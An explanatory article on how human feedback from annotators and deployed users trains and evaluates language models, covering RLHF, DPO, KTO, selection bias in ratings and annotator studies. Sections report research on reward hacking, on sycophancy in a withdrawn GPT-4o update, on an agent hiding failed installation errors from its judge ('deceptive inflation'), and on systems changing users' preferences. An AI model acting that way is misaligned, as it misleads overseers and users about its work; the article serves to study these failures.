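# Human feedback for aligning AI with human values: curated training data, feedback on deployed behaviour, and how organisations collect both

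## The two kinds of human feedback and how each reaches a model

In the training of artificial intelligence (AI), human feedback means people's judgements about a system's output, which developers use to change or check the system. It is best known for its use with large language models, the programs behind coding assistants and chatbots such as ChatGPT. A language model first learns to predict the next word across a huge body of text. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) pointed out in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* that this aim differs from following a user's instructions helpfully and safely. Without further training, a model often makes up facts or ignores the request. Developers use human feedback to narrow this gap. The wider effort to make AI systems act on people's intentions and values is called alignment.

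Developers get human judgements in two ways. They can choose people, give them written instructions and pay them for demonstrations, comparisons or ratings, which produces curated training data. They can also collect deployment feedback from people using a system, who rate replies, complain, rephrase a request, or keep or delete a suggested edit. This feedback arrives for as long as the system runs. The two kinds differ in how the judgements are obtained, and both can end up in the same training run. A judgement of either kind may record what a person values, or only what pleased them when they gave it.

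Suppose a programmer pastes a short function into a coding assistant and asks whether it is ready to use. The function averages exam marks, but it crashes on an empty list because it divides by zero. The assistant could write a blunt reply that names the crash, points to the line and gives a fix, or a soft reply that praises the tidy layout and mentions near the end that unusual inputs might need attention.

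On the curated route, an annotator (a person recruited to write, compare or rate model replies) sees the blunt and the soft reply side by side. Her guidelines put accuracy above tone, and she has time to run the code, though she will never use the function herself. She picks the blunt reply. On the deployment route, the programmer sees only the blunt reply, late in the evening, when he had hoped for a yes. He presses thumbs-down, which is explicit feedback, a deliberate rating. Then he fixes the bug as the reply suggested. The fix is implicit feedback, a judgement that the model's developer has to infer from his actions. His two judgements conflict, and a developer who logs only the thumbs-down will record the reply as bad.

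### From an annotator's choice to a changed model

An annotator can also write the ideal reply herself. In supervised fine-tuning, developers continue training the model on prompts paired with these written replies, so that it gives such replies a higher probability. This depends on people who can write good answers, and Lambert observes in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on the method, that telling a good answer from a bad one is much easier than producing one. Developers therefore also use pairwise comparisons, in which they show an annotator two replies to the same prompt and ask which is better.

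A single choice between two replies applies to one prompt only. To extend the annotators' judgements to new prompts, developers train a reward model, usually a language model whose output layer they have replaced so that it produces one number, a score for a reply. They fit the scores with a formula that the statisticians Bradley and Terry published in 1952. If replies A and B have scores r_A and r_B, the probability that a judge prefers A is

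$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A}+e^{r_B}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_A-r_B)}}$$

Say the reward model scores the blunt reply 2.0 and the soft reply 0.5. The difference is 1.5, and 1/(1 + e^−1.5) is about 0.82, so the model predicts an 82% chance that an annotator will choose the blunt reply. The training penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the annotator's actual choice, which is 0.20 if she chose the blunt reply and 1.70 if she chose the soft one. If she chose the soft reply, the training step moves the two scores towards each other, and it changes them much more than if she had chosen the blunt one.

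Scores of 12.0 and 10.5 would have given the same 82% because, as Lambert stresses, only the difference between scores matters. A reward score therefore has no absolute meaning and only ranks a reply against other replies to the same prompt. The annotator's choice produces a usable label even when both replies are wrong.

The reward model then stands in for the annotator. The language model writes replies to fresh prompts, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm (traditionally proximal policy optimisation, or PPO) shifts the language model towards replies with higher scores. This is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Developers do not maximise the score alone. They subtract a penalty for drifting away from the starting model:

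$$r(x,y) - \beta \log\frac{\pi(y|x)}{\pi_{ref}(y|x)}$$

Here x is the prompt, y the reply, π the probability that the model in training gives to that reply, π_ref the probability that the starting model gave it, and β the strength of the penalty. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) explains that the reward model is reliable only on text resembling what annotators compared, and that without the penalty the language model would start producing text for which the scores are meaningless. It would also tend to collapse into a few high-scoring replies. The general name for this problem is reward hacking, which means raising the measured reward without doing what the reward was meant to measure. For instance, if annotators tended to choose longer answers, a model can raise its score by padding.

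### InstructGPT, the historical example

OpenAI combined these steps in InstructGPT, which Ouyang and colleagues described in 2022. The company hired about 40 contractors through the freelance site Upwork and the data company Scale AI, after testing how well candidates recognised sensitive or harmful material. The contractors' demonstrations went into a fine-tuning set of about 13,000 prompts. For the reward model, contractors ranked four to nine replies to each of 33,000 prompts. This is quicker than judging pairs one by one, because a ranking of nine replies contains 36 pairs. The reinforcement-learning stage used another 31,000 prompts and no new human labels.

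Labelers (the paper's word for annotators) preferred the largest InstructGPT model to GPT-3, a model of the same size trained without the feedback, in 85% of comparisons. They even preferred an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model, to the GPT-3 with 175 billion. A separate group of labelers who had produced none of the training data had similar preferences, so the model had not merely fitted the tastes of the 40 people who produced it. However, both groups were paid contractors from the same vendors, and they had to guess what each prompt's writer had wanted.

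Most of InstructGPT's prompts came from customers who had typed them into OpenAI's Playground, a web page for trying out models. Users repeatedly saw a notice there that their data could be used to train later models. InstructGPT therefore combined prompts from deployment with judgements from the curated route.

The labelers agreed with one another about 73% of the time. The reward model predicted their choices 72% of the time, and 70% for labelers whose data it had not trained on. A single score cannot show whether the other quarter of the choices reflected carelessness or real differences in what people value.

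Written instructions also affect how the finished model behaves. OpenAI had told its labelers to reward epistemic humility, or willingness to admit uncertainty, and Ouyang and colleagues suspected that this was partly why InstructGPT hedged on simple questions with a clear answer. An annotator following that instruction might well have chosen the soft reply about the exam marks. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledged that they had captured the preferences of the labelers, which were shaped by the instructions, by the fact that it was a paid job and by who was paying, and indirectly those of the researchers who wrote the instructions.

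### Direct preference optimisation and on-policy data

RLHF is slow and often unstable, since it involves training several models and generating text throughout. Rafailov and colleagues found a way to skip the separate reward model. Their method, direct preference optimisation (DPO), starts from a known result: the model that best satisfies the RLHF objective above gives each reply its old probability multiplied by e^(r/β), and then rescaled so that the probabilities add up to one. Turning that relation round expresses the reward in terms of the model itself:

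$$r(x,y) = \beta \log\frac{\pi(y|x)}{\pi_{ref}(y|x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

The rescaling factor Z(x) is very expensive to compute, because it is a sum over every possible reply. But it depends only on the prompt. The Bradley-Terry formula uses the difference between the rewards of two replies to one prompt, so Z(x) cancels, and what remains is a penalty that the developer can compute from the language model and the starting model:

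$$-\log \sigma\left(\beta \log\frac{\pi(A|x)}{\pi_{ref}(A|x)} - \beta \log\frac{\pi(B|x)}{\pi_{ref}(B|x)}\right)$$

where A is the reply the annotator chose, B the one she rejected, and σ(z) is 1/(1 + e^−z), the same S-shaped curve as before. Each training step raises the probability of the blunt reply and lowers that of the soft one, most strongly where the model currently ranks them the wrong way round. In tests on models of up to 6 billion parameters, DPO did as well as or better than PPO at controlling sentiment, summarising and answering single questions. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) credits it with simpler and steadier training. None of this alters what the data mean. DPO takes over the Bradley-Terry assumption and whatever biases the annotators had.

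Both methods work best on on-policy data, meaning data produced by the same version of the model that is being trained. A comparison between two replies that the current model would never write gives it little to correct. Lambert notes that people who work with preference data use the term loosely, for replies from the same family of models, and that the need for such data is widely assumed but thinly documented. For curated data it creates a scheduling problem. A typical contract with a data vendor runs for about six weeks with weekly deliveries, much of the early material goes to waste, and the model keeps changing in the meantime. (Demonstrations escape the problem, since fine-tuning on them involves no comparison with the model's own replies.)

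Feedback on a live product is always feedback on the deployed model's outputs. Cursor, which makes a coding tool, has publicly gone furthest in training on such feedback. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, March 2026) describes a cycle of about five hours in which Cursor collects users' reactions to its Composer model, updates the model, tests it and releases the new version. At that speed, the data are strictly on-policy, or nearly so.

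### What users leave behind

Explicit ratings, such as thumbs, hearts and stars, are the most familiar kind of deployment feedback, but they are scarce. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports that about 0.1% of the messages from Meta's chatbot receive a heart. The paper calls this signal implicit, although users leave a heart deliberately, by pressing and holding a message. Hearts cluster in emotional conversation, recommendations and personal writing, and people often use one to end a chat warmly, so correct technical answers will receive few. Some products also ask users for explicit comparisons. ChatGPT, for example, has at times shown two replies and asked which the user prefers, which gives the developer a preference pair without an annotator.

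Follow-up messages carry more information. If the programmer writes back that the crash is on a different line, the developer learns what was wrong with the answer, but if he only rephrases his question, the developer has to infer that the first answer didn't solve the problem. Developers can also use written criticism fairly directly in training. *Training Language Models with Language Feedback* (2022) describes one procedure, which is to give a model its own reply and the criticism, have it generate several revisions, score these by how well they incorporate the criticism, and fine-tune on the best. In a small test that involved removing offensive words from a sentence, only the largest models of the time could use the feedback to any extent, and they succeeded in under 40% of cases.

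Behavioural outcomes require nothing extra from the user. Cursor measures whether an edit by its model persists in the user's code, and whether the user's next message shows dissatisfaction. The developer still needs a rule that turns behaviour into a label, and such rules are crude. In an open experiment with code completion, RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment* counts a suggestion as accepted if the user presses the Tab key, and as rejected if the user edits something else or doesn't press Tab within ten seconds, even if the user is still considering it. Still, this sort of data would include the programmer's bug fix, whereas his thumbs-down showed only that he was annoyed.

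The last form of deployment feedback is reviewed transcripts and incident reports, where someone reads the conversation afterwards or reports that something went wrong. Had the assistant given the soft reply, the programmer might have thanked it and put the function into use, and a school's marks page would have crashed weeks later, too late for any rating given that evening to reflect it. Incident reports are few and slow to arrive, but they are the form of deployment feedback most likely to include people other than the user.

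### Learning from a rating that has no pair

The programmer gave the blunt reply a thumbs-down but never saw the soft reply, so there is no B for the Bradley-Terry formula. The developer cannot pair his thumbs-down with another user's thumbs-up for a soup recipe, because the two ratings belong to different prompts. In DPO, the term Z(x) would no longer cancel, because it depends on the prompt.

Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *KTO*, designed a method for single replies that carry only the label desirable or undesirable. Kahneman-Tversky Optimisation takes its name from the two psychologists whose prospect theory describes how people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point. In DPO the rejected reply acts as that reference point. KTO puts an average in its place. It takes r, the logarithm of how much more probable the reply has become since the start of training, subtracts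 z₀, a measure of how far the model has drifted overall, and passes the result through the S-shaped curve:

$$v = \lambda_D\,\sigma(\beta(r - z_0)) \text{ if desirable}, \qquad v = \lambda_U\,\sigma(\beta(z_0 - r)) \text{ if undesirable}$$

Training maximises v. If the model makes a good reply more probable through a blunt change that also affects everything else, z₀ rises along with r and v does not increase, so the model has to learn what distinguishes that reply. The weights λ_D and λ_U correct for an imbalance between desirable and undesirable examples. With ten undesirable examples for every desirable one, the paper recommends counting each desirable example 10 to 15 times as heavily.

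KTO matched or beat DPO on models from 1 to 30 billion parameters. On one 7-billion-parameter model, it still beat DPO after the researchers discarded 90% of the desirable examples. The method has since become a standard reference. *SLIME* (2026) presents its formula as background for a newer technique, and *Aligning Diffusion Language Models via Unpaired Preference Optimization* (2025) adapts it to language models with a different architecture. But the original experiments ran largely on public comparison datasets, which Ethayarajh and colleagues split up by treating every chosen reply as desirable and every rejected one as undesirable. They call that assumption naive and say that tests in real deployments are still needed. Their experiments show that a model can learn from unpaired labels, but not whether thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from a live product are good labels.

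The S-shaped curve gives some protection against mistaken labels because it flattens at both ends. A label that contradicts the model very strongly has almost no influence, so an accidental thumbs-down on an excellent reply does little damage. However, a rare but justified complaint may have just as little effect. Where users disagree, KTO in its default setting favours the majority, so if most programmers dislike hearing about their bugs, it will train the assistant to soften its replies.

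Another option is to keep the reward model and train it on single replies. Han and colleagues at Meta built a classifier that estimates the probability that a reply will receive a heart. They used a million examples from live conversations and raised the share with hearts from 0.1% to 10% so that the classifier had enough to learn from. They counted every reply without a heart as a negative, though nearly all the users who received those replies had expressed no opinion. The classifier therefore learned which replies prompt people to leave a heart, and that may have little to do with which replies are good.

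### What developers do with the feedback

All the methods above change the model. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company first fine-tunes its chat models on ideal replies from people or existing models. It then applies reinforcement learning with several reward signals, for things such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answers. How it weights these signals shapes the model's behaviour.

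Feedback can also be used to test a model without changing it. Before a wider release, OpenAI runs A/B tests, which randomly assign users to different versions of a product, and compares thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use. Han and colleagues run their heart classifier on a fixed set of prompts to predict how well users will like a new model. Using the same signal for training and testing is risky, because a model trained to get thumbs-up ratings will do well on a test that counts them, whatever behaviour earns them. For example, OpenAI trained its April 2025 update to GPT-4o partly on thumbs data, and the update looked good in A/B tests. The company withdrew it within days because it was sycophantic, telling users what they wanted to hear at the expense of accuracy or their interests.

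Feedback can also lead a developer to revise its behaviour document, a written statement of how its model should behave. OpenAI's is called the Model Spec, and the company's testers judge the model against it. If many replies about bugs get a thumbs-down, for example, staff might read a sample to find out why. Users may simply resent corrections they asked for, in which case the existing rule should stay. But if the assistant is listing the one fatal bug after a dozen remarks on style, staff would add a rule that the most serious fault comes first. A person thus interprets the complaint before it affects the model. The new rule can then go into the annotators' guidelines, so that the complaint reaches the model as curated training data.

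| | Curated training data | Deployment feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Who judges | Annotators whom the developer selects, trains and pays; about 40 for InstructGPT | Users, plus people who review transcripts or report incidents |
| What they see | Usually several replies side by side, with guidelines; seldom the user's purpose or what happened later | Usually one reply, within their own task; sometimes its consequences |
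| Timing | In batches over weeks, before or between training runs | Continuously, from seconds after a reply to months later |
| Coverage | Prompts the developer picks, which can include rare or dangerous ones; every item gets a judgement | Whatever people happen to use the product for; most replies get no rating |
| Cost | High per judgement; roughly half a million dollars for a smaller vendor contract, by Lambert's estimate | Low per judgement; the expense lies in logging, filtering and interpretation |
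| Consent | Annotators take on the judging as a paid task | Users may have seen only a general notice, and may not realise that an edit or a rephrased question counts as feedback |

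## What theory predicts about learning from each kind

If values depend on the situation and change over time, curated training data start to become outdated as soon as annotators produce them, while deployment feedback can keep up with the changes. This is the main theoretical argument for deployment feedback, and it is a strong one, provided the feedback measures the right thing.

### The argument for continual learning

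Behdin, Roice and Mesbahi (2026), in *Position*, object to training an agent, freezing it at release and retraining it only when its performance has slipped. They assume that the real world is too complex for the agent ever to reach the best possible behaviour, either because it cannot represent that behaviour or because finding it would take too much data and computing power. They also assume that a reward signal remains available after release. They call this combination measurable deployment. Where it holds, the agent could still improve on any behaviour it settles on, so the best agent never stops learning. Checkers is an exception, because a program has solved the game completely and would gain nothing from further learning.

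The world also changes after release. Behdin and colleagues list four ways this happens: the agent's own actions affect what it encounters next, outside conditions shift, people revise their goals, and situations arise that the training never covered. For a coding assistant, these might be users checking its work less each month, a new version of a programming language, a stricter security policy, and requests for a new kind of program.

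Behdin and colleagues cite the ride-hailing company Lyft as one case. In 2021, its system for matching drivers to riders began to learn from the outcome of each match, and Lyft credited it with more than $30 million a year in extra revenue. But a completed ride is close to what the company wanted, and a chatbot has no equivalent. Behdin and colleagues restrict their claim to cases where the signal "exists and can be trusted", but they count click-through rates and accepted code suggestions as reliable feedback with little argument.

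They concede that periodic retraining is also a form of adaptation, with people deciding when it happens. They answer the objection that developers can test a fixed model more thoroughly by arguing that a fixed model becomes unsafe as the world changes, and they recommend constant monitoring and a fallback version. This reply works well for a robot with worn joints, but less well where the reward is human approval, because the agent may then be getting better at something nobody wanted.

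A developer who treats a kept edit as approval is doing a simple form of inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), inferring people's goals from their behaviour. *Data for IRL*, a summary of a summer research project, derives what such inference would need. It would need data from many contexts because values vary with context, a continuous stream of data because values change, and a diverse population because values differ between people, although shared values let a developer use data from many people to learn about one. It would also need more data and better models of how people decide, because people don't always act on their values. Deployment feedback meets the first three requirements better than any commissioned dataset could.

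The same post also describes how the inference can fail. A walker who takes the long way round because he doesn't know the shortcut looks like someone who values something on the long route. A programmer who deletes a correct suggestion because he mistakenly believes it is slow looks like one who deletes a bad suggestion. Someone who gives in to a craving looks like someone who doesn't care about his health. Short records make the inference harder. In one small example, a fragment of a path was consistent with six destinations. The post describes its requirements as "armchair reasoning", and a sceptical reader commented that varied contexts are a minor obstacle. In his view, the hard problems are that people plan badly and know less than the AI does, and a continuous stream of data solves neither.

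### People who rate are not a random sample

Suppose a coding assistant gives 1,000 replies that are accurate but unwelcome and 1,000 that are agreeable. The figures in this table are invented, apart from the factor of 2.5.

| | Accurate but unwelcome | Agreeable |
|---|---|---|
| Replies that are right | 900 of 1,000 | 600 of 1,000 |
| Thumbs-up | 10 (1%) | 30 (3%) |
| Thumbs-down | 30 (3%) | 10 (1%) |
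| Approval among rated replies | 25% | 75% |
| Estimated share right, if dissatisfied users are 2.5 times as likely to rate | 45% | 88% |
| Expected result of auditing 100 random replies | 90 right | 60 right |

A developer who chooses a style by approval will pick the agreeable one, which is wrong four times as often as the other. In both groups, 96% of replies received no rating.

Survey researchers reweight unrepresentative samples. If users rate recipes twice as often as code, each recipe rating counts half as much as a code rating. Reweighting changes nothing here, because both groups have the same 4% rating rate and so get equal weights.

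Morandi and Viswanathan (2026), in *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback*, tested the limits of such corrections on a public dataset of replies scored by GPT-4. They treated those scores as the truth and simulated users who rated only some of the replies. The true share of good replies was 62.5%. When only the topic affected who rated, reweighting came within a fraction of a percentage point of that share. When dissatisfied users were up to ten times as likely to rate as satisfied ones, the raw average was 26%, and reweighting raised it only to 38%.

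The reason is a shortage of equations. Let q be the share of good replies, r₊ the chance that a user who received a good reply presses thumbs-up, and r₋ the chance that a user who received a bad one presses thumbs-down. The developer observes

$$P(\text{thumbs-up}) = q\,r_+ \qquad P(\text{thumbs-down}) = (1-q)\,r_-$$

which makes two equations in three unknowns. For the accurate replies, the observed 1% and 3% fit the truth, with q at 90%, r₊ at 1.1% and r₋ at 30%. They fit equally well with q at 25% and both rates at 4%. More ratings would measure the 1% and the 3% more precisely without favouring either explanation.

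Morandi and Viswanathan fill the gap with outside knowledge of how people use rating buttons. They assume that roughly 7% of satisfied users rate and that dissatisfied users are roughly 2.5 times as likely to. This brings their estimate to 55%, with a range of 38% to 72%. However, the simulation favours their assumption because it draws the satisfied users' rates from a range centred on the same 7%. In the invented example, the factor of 2.5 gives 45% and 88%, which are still in the wrong order. The correction fails because willingness to complain depends on the style of the reply, and in the agreeable group satisfied users rate more readily than dissatisfied ones.

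The equations also assume that only good replies get a thumbs-up. If users give one because a reply flattered them, the ratings measure the wrong thing, and no weighting will fix that.

A random audit avoids both problems. The developer draws replies at random, whether or not anyone rated them, and has a competent person run the code. With 100 replies from each group, the expected gap is 30 percentage points and its sampling error about 6, so 200 checks are very likely to rank the two styles correctly. Morandi and Viswanathan recommend using a small labelled set of this kind to measure directly the bias that remains after correction. The auditor has to judge whether the reply is right, because asking a random sample of users how much they liked it would remove the self-selection but not the preference for agreeable replies. Audits are poor at finding rare faults, because a sample of 100 will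 miss a fault that affects one reply in a thousand about nine times out of ten.

Implicit feedback also has a selection problem. Users often copy a factual answer into a document but seldom copy a reply from casual conversation, even one they enjoyed. *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) models the probability of a copy as the probability that the user likes the reply multiplied by the probability that they are inclined to act on it. A user may not copy a reply because they disliked it or because they were not inclined to act on it, so treating silence as disapproval, as Meta's classifier did with missing hearts, counts some liked replies as disliked. The method estimates both probabilities and uses them to weight the possible explanations for each uncopied reply. The paper proves that this removes the bias if the estimates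 are correct, which a developer cannot confirm from the copying data alone. The tests used simulated copying.

Annotators judge every reply they receive, so their feedback is not skewed towards replies that annoyed them. The bias comes instead from the developer's choice of annotators and prompts. This bias is easier to correct because the developer knows who the annotators are and can recruit others.

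### Judging before the consequences appear

Even a random sample of users would rate the reply before knowing how it turned out. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes foresight value, the benefit a person expects given her beliefs after the conversation, from hindsight value, which depends on what then happens. Because the conversation shapes her beliefs, a model can raise foresight value by making her too optimistic.

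One experiment compared two versions of a shopping chatbot, one trained on immediate judgements and the other on judgements made after a simulated outcome. A language model stood in for the human judges. Two hundred people then used one version or the other to look for a product with a required feature, such as a particular screen resolution. Right after the conversation, they rated the two versions almost the same on a five-point scale, 3.74 for the one trained on immediate judgements and 3.69 for the other. After they learned whether the product had the feature, the ratings were 2.65 and 3.71. The regret rate, based on whether buyers chose to return the product, was 64% for the first version and 23% for the second. An A/B test on immediate ratings would have shown no meaningful difference between the two.

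The simulated outcomes don't have to be accurate to help. Each outcome is predicted without reference to what the chatbot said, so the chatbot gains nothing by exaggerating. But the shopping task had a short list of features and a clear test of success. A simulation of the programmer's marks page would have to include the case where the list is empty. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that longer chains of consequences will need something more elaborate.

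This problem affects annotators at least as much as users, because annotators never act on the reply. After deployment, a developer can at least observe real outcomes, by asking the user again a month later or checking whether they returned the product. But waiting for outcomes conflicts with learning quickly from on-policy data, because the developer may have replaced the version that gave the advice by the time the outcome is known.

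### Judging without seeing everything

Sometimes the judge doesn't see a relevant fact that already exists when she gives her rating. ChatGPT reads web pages that the user never opens, and a coding agent may run hundreds of commands before it reports back. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, analyse RLHF in such cases. They keep the usual formula for how a judge chooses between two options but replace the true value of each option with the value she expects from what she saw, so training favours whatever looks best to her.

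In an example from Lang and colleagues, an agent has to install a graphics driver and then the CUDA package, while the judge reads only a log. If the CUDA installation fails, an error appears in the log unless the agent has added an instruction that discards error messages. When the log doesn't mention CUDA, the judge cannot tell whether the agent skipped the installation or hid a failed one. If she thinks hiding is unlikely, a hidden failure looks better to her than a visible one, and the agent learns to hide errors. Lang and colleagues call it deceptive inflation when an agent gets a better evaluation by making the judge overestimate its work.

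A distrustful judge produces a different fault. If she assumes that silence means the agent skipped the job, it will learn to prove it did the work by printing long logs she would rather not read. This is overjustification, where the agent corrects her low opinion by behaving in a way that is worse overall. Lang and colleagues compare it to a doctoral student who spends the whole weekly meeting on last week's work and leaves no time for next steps. They prove that if training on partial observations leads to behaviour that is not the best, and the best behaviour does not look best to the judge, the trained agent must show at least one of these faults. The proof assumes that a given course of events always looks the same to the judge, and it covers DPO as well as RLHF.

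Even unlimited comparisons and an exact account of the judge's beliefs would not solve this. A successful CUDA installation looks the same to her whether or not the agent was discarding errors, so the developer can infer only the average value she places on the two. A reward model that gives a huge score to success with hidden errors and a low score to success without them can fit her choices perfectly, and the developer could not rule it out. In other cases, including the one with the long logs, knowing what the judge believes is enough to recover what she wants.

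The result applies to annotators as much as to users, but the developer can give annotators the full record and pay them to read it. Few users would read it unpaid. Lang and colleagues suggest combining a few of these expensive judgements with many cheap ones based on only part of the record. An audit helps here only if the auditor sees more than the original judge did.

### Preferences that the system can change

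All these corrections assume that people want something definite and that feedback measures it badly. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) drop the first assumption in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*. The usual mathematical model of an agent contains states, actions and a fixed reward for each step. In their model, the reward also depends on θ, the person's state of mind (preferences, beliefs and emotions), and the agent's actions can change θ.

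Their main example is Bob, whose AI system can show him conspiracy theories. In his original state of mind, being shown one is worth −100 to him. It also turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and from then on each further theory is worth +100. Suppose the developer trains the system to maximise the total of Bob's evaluations over H steps, each made in the state of mind he is in at that moment:

$$U = \sum_{t=0}^{H-1} R_{\theta_t}(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1})$$

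where s is the state of the world, a the action and R the reward. After three steps the total is −100 + 100 + 100 = 100. For three or more steps, the best policy is always to convert Bob, although he would have objected at the start. Carroll and colleagues argue that recommender systems trained on engagement have this objective, and a chatbot trained over long periods on its users' thumbs would come close to it.

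The developer could instead evaluate every step by Bob's initial state of mind, θ₀. A developer can end up doing this by training a reward model once and then optimising against it. The system then has no incentive to convert Bob, but if he was already a conspiracy theorist when the developer collected the data, it will keep him one. Retraining on fresh feedback may not change this, because he will ask for more of the same. Carroll and colleagues call this reward lock-in.

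A third possibility is to evaluate everything by Bob's final state of mind, which rewards the system for changing it, even in a single step. They consider ordinary RLHF similar to this. Annotators compare replies after reading them, so a reply can win a single comparison by influencing them, whether it flatters them, sounds authoritative or leaves something out. Gradual change over months of use is mainly a risk for users, because annotators move on to other prompts and the developer can replace them.

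Limiting how far ahead the system plans is only a partial defence. A system that looks one reply ahead cannot learn a plan to persuade someone over ten conversations. But it will choose clickbait, which gains attention now and loses trust later, because the loss falls outside its horizon. YouTube explored longer horizons partly for that reason. However, Carroll and colleagues study a simplified setting in which a person has two possible states of mind and cannot return to the first after leaving it. They prove that a long enough horizon always makes influence worthwhile in this setting if the average reward is higher after the change than it could be without it.

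They compared eight possible objectives and found that each either permits influence people would object to or is too cautious to be practical. The most cautious allows the system to act only if the person would prefer that to inaction in every state of mind they could reach. In Bob's case, the system would do nothing. Their examples are deliberately tiny, and whether language models learn such behaviour has to be tested in experiments, some of which use simulated users. Influence is also not always bad. If the same numbers described a man who hates his first month of exercise and then comes to love it, many people would want the system to persist. The mathematics is the same in both cases, so we can't use it to distinguish legitimate influence from manipulation.

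The case for continual learning is weakest when a system can change its users' preferences. Behdin and colleagues give a recommender that does this as an example of why an agent must keep adapting. For Carroll and colleagues, the same adaptation could reward the system for changing those preferences. A developer could withhold the system from a random group of users and compare how the two groups' preferences develop. That would show whether the system had changed people like Bob, but the developer would still have to decide whether to follow Bob's earlier preferences or his current ones.

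## Studies of feedback collected on purpose from annotators and the public

A developer can choose between a person's earlier and later preferences only if someone has asked that person about them. For curated training data, developers have mostly asked small groups of paid workers. Published studies show who these workers were, how much they agreed, and how well their judgements represented other people's.

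### Who the annotators were

*The Past, Present and Better Future of Feedback Learning* (Kirk, Bean and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 95 papers on adapting language models to human preferences or values. Most of them relied on fewer than 100 people to guide or evaluate a model, and a few of those people often did most of the work. Twenty people supplied 80% of the feedback for an early Anthropic assistant, and five supplied half of it for OpenAI's WebGPT, a model that answered questions by browsing the web. In at least 13 papers, the researchers did some of the work themselves, such as writing prompts or judging outputs. Of the 50 papers that used human feedback to steer large language models, only nine documented their workforce well.

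Kirk and colleagues describe this workforce as overwhelmingly American, English-speaking and aged 25 to 34, though that doesn't fit every project. Chalkidis (2025) notes in *Decoding Alignment* that 53% of InstructGPT's labelers were in South-East Asia and 17% in the United States, while Anthropic's early crowdworkers were all in the United States and 68% were white. Most people in both groups had a university degree.

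Chalkidis looked for answers to ten questions in the public documents of six model families: GPT, Claude, Gemini, Llama, Gemma and Qwen. The developers of all six pursue some version of helpfulness, harmlessness and truthfulness. Kirk and colleagues had already objected that people agree on such words because each reader understands them differently. The companies appear to choose these aims themselves, though Chalkidis found no statement of who chose them in the documents for Llama, Gemma and Qwen.

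The documents also seldom explain what an annotator should do when two aims conflict. OpenAI told InstructGPT's labelers to put helpfulness first when they produced training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness first when they evaluated the finished models. Meta told the people writing demonstrations for Llama 2 to put harmlessness first on risky prompts. An annotator with the same values could therefore have handled the same request differently for each company.

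Most of Chalkidis's findings come from documents published in 2022 and 2023. Later documents focus on test results and new abilities, and contain little or nothing about who judged the replies. He suggests possible reasons, including commercial secrecy, having nothing new to report and the growing use of AI-written data. Outsiders can no longer check whose judgements went into the model, though an unpublished process may still be careful.

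### How preferences differ between people

Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024), in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, set out to record who gave each judgement. In late 2023 they paid 1,500 people from 75 countries £9 an hour to talk to 21 language models. They recruited samples of 300 people each in Britain and the United States to match the country's census on age, gender and ethnicity, and ran 33 smaller national studies elsewhere.

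Participants first described their background and wrote a few sentences on how an AI should behave. They then held up to six conversations: two on any subject, two on something that reflected their values and two on something controversial in their community. For each conversation, they wrote their own opening prompt, read replies from up to four models and rated each one on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". They continued the conversation with the model they had rated highest. The researchers gave no guidelines on what makes a reply good, because these would have hidden the differences they wanted to measure. The dataset contains 8,011 conversations and 68,371 rated replies.

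People's backgrounds somewhat influenced what they discussed. For example, older participants brought up elections and travel more often, and women and non-binary participants brought up gender and LGBTQ+ issues more often than men. But people from different groups asked many of the same questions. One set of near-identical prompts asking whether God exists came from seven religious and seven irreligious participants. People still rated replies differently when they had asked the same thing, so their disagreement wasn't only due to topic.

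The models' rankings changed with the group of participants. Mistral 7B rose seven places among participants in Africa, Llama 7B fell seven places in Asia, and Google's PaLM 2 fell four places in the United States. Some of this may be chance, since rankings based on random samples of 100 participants also varied widely. The rankings also changed with the subject. Zephyr 7B did well in controversial conversations and poorly in open ones, while Claude 2 did the opposite.

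Kirk and colleagues then simulated a developer choosing one model for everybody. They drew a panel of participants at random, picked the model the panel rated highest, and measured how much other people in the country liked that model. Panels of ten were more likely to pick a poor model than panels of 100. In the American sample, all-male panels chose models that the population liked less than those chosen by mixed panels of the same size. All-white panels appeared to choose slightly better for the population on average, but worse for non-white participants.

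Even the best choice of model for the American sample had only a 45% chance of being a participant's favourite when compared with three others. Random choice would give 25%, so people did share some preferences. The participants were all English-speaking crowdworkers, more Western and educated than the world's population, and the models had instructions to keep replies under 50 words. PRISM shows that the choice of participants affects which model wins, but its rankings don't represent whole continents.

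### How far annotators agree, and why they don't

To measure agreement directly, researchers give the same item to several people. In one of the latest such measurements, *Rubric-Calibrated Preferences* (2026) reports that pairs of annotators chose the same winner in 72.1% of cases. That is close to the 73% OpenAI reported for InstructGPT's labelers in 2022, although the tasks differ. Two people choosing at random between two options would agree about half the time, and Fleiss's kappa corrects for this:

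$$\kappa = \frac{P_o - P_e}{1 - P_e}$$

P_o is the observed agreement and P_e is the agreement expected by chance. The score ranges from 0 for chance agreement to 1 for complete agreement. If P_e were exactly 0.5, observed agreement of 72.1% would give (0.721 − 0.5)/0.5, or about 0.44. The paper reports 0.421 because Fleiss's method estimates chance agreement from how often annotators chose each option. The annotators achieved a little over 40% of the agreement possible beyond chance.

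Kappa can mislead when one answer is rare, so a low kappa alone doesn't show that annotators were careless. On a yes-or-no question about completeness, the annotators answered yes only 11.8% of the time, and kappa was 0.411. Gwet's AC1, a statistic less sensitive to rare answers, was 0.846 for the same data.

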